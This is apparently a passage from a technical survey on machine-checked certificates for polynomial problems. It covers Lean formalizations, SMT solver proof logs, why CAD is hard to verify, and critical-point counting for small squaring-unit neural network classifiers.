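Recent work uses Lean to check certificates for several kinds of polynomial problems. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) proves a polynomial inequality in eleven variables. AI tools produced both the certificates and the Lean proof, but the result depends on exact checks of the certificates. *Robust Strictly Positive Real Synthesis for Sixth-Order Interval Polynomial Families* (2026) treats a control problem and stores its polynomial identities as fixed expressions that Lean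 checks, so the proof does not depend on the numerical searches that preceded them. *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (2026) uses an external algebra system to compute Gröbner bases and Lean to certify the results.

Long calculations can be slow in Lean's kernel, so some proofs use compiled code instead. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026), which concerns computer-assisted proofs about differential equations, explains that Lean records each compiled check as an extra axiom, so the theorem also depends on the compiler being correct. The framework's results on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, depend on seven such axioms, while the control proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

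### Proof logs from SMT solvers

An SMT solver that answers "unsatisfiable" could record its reasoning as a log for another program to check. This is straightforward for many arithmetic methods because, as Kremer (2022) observes in *Formal proofs for Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings*, the facts they use are easy to prove, even though they may be hard to find. Incremental linearization, for example, treats a product such as x² as an unknown and adds linear facts about it, such as x² ≥ 2ax − a², which follows from (x − a)² ≥ 0.

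*Lean-SMT* (2025) presents a tool that proves goals in Lean with the help of an SMT solver. Mascarenhas, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of a Proof Calculus for Incremental Linearization*, extended the tool to nonlinear problems. They proved in Lean that the rules used in cvc5's incremental linearization logs are sound, and the extended tool rebuilds those logs as Lean proofs. The method is incomplete, so it leaves some true properties unproved.

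The complete methods, CAD and coverings, are harder to log in a form that a proof assistant can check. When a solver excludes the values of x₁ between −0.054 and 0.1 for the small classifier, it relies on the theorem that justifies CAD's projection. A log can list the polynomials and the sample points, but a proof assistant can accept the step only if someone has proved that theorem in it for the relevant number of variables. This is a large part of why CAD itself is so hard to verify.

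Critical-point methods sometimes allow a simpler check. Following paths numerically may miss a critical point, but the generic ED degree is an upper bound on the number of isolated solutions. If a program finds that many distinct solutions and proves with interval arithmetic that a true solution lies near each one, it has found them all. For the small classifier, four solutions suffice. The check fails for networks with narrow layers, because they have fewer critical points than the generic count. Alexandr and colleagues computed 36 for a network with three inputs and hidden layers of three and two squaring units, where the generic count is 52. They describe finding the exact number for deep networks as an open problem in general, so a program that finds 36 solutions cannot yet prove by counting that its list is complete.
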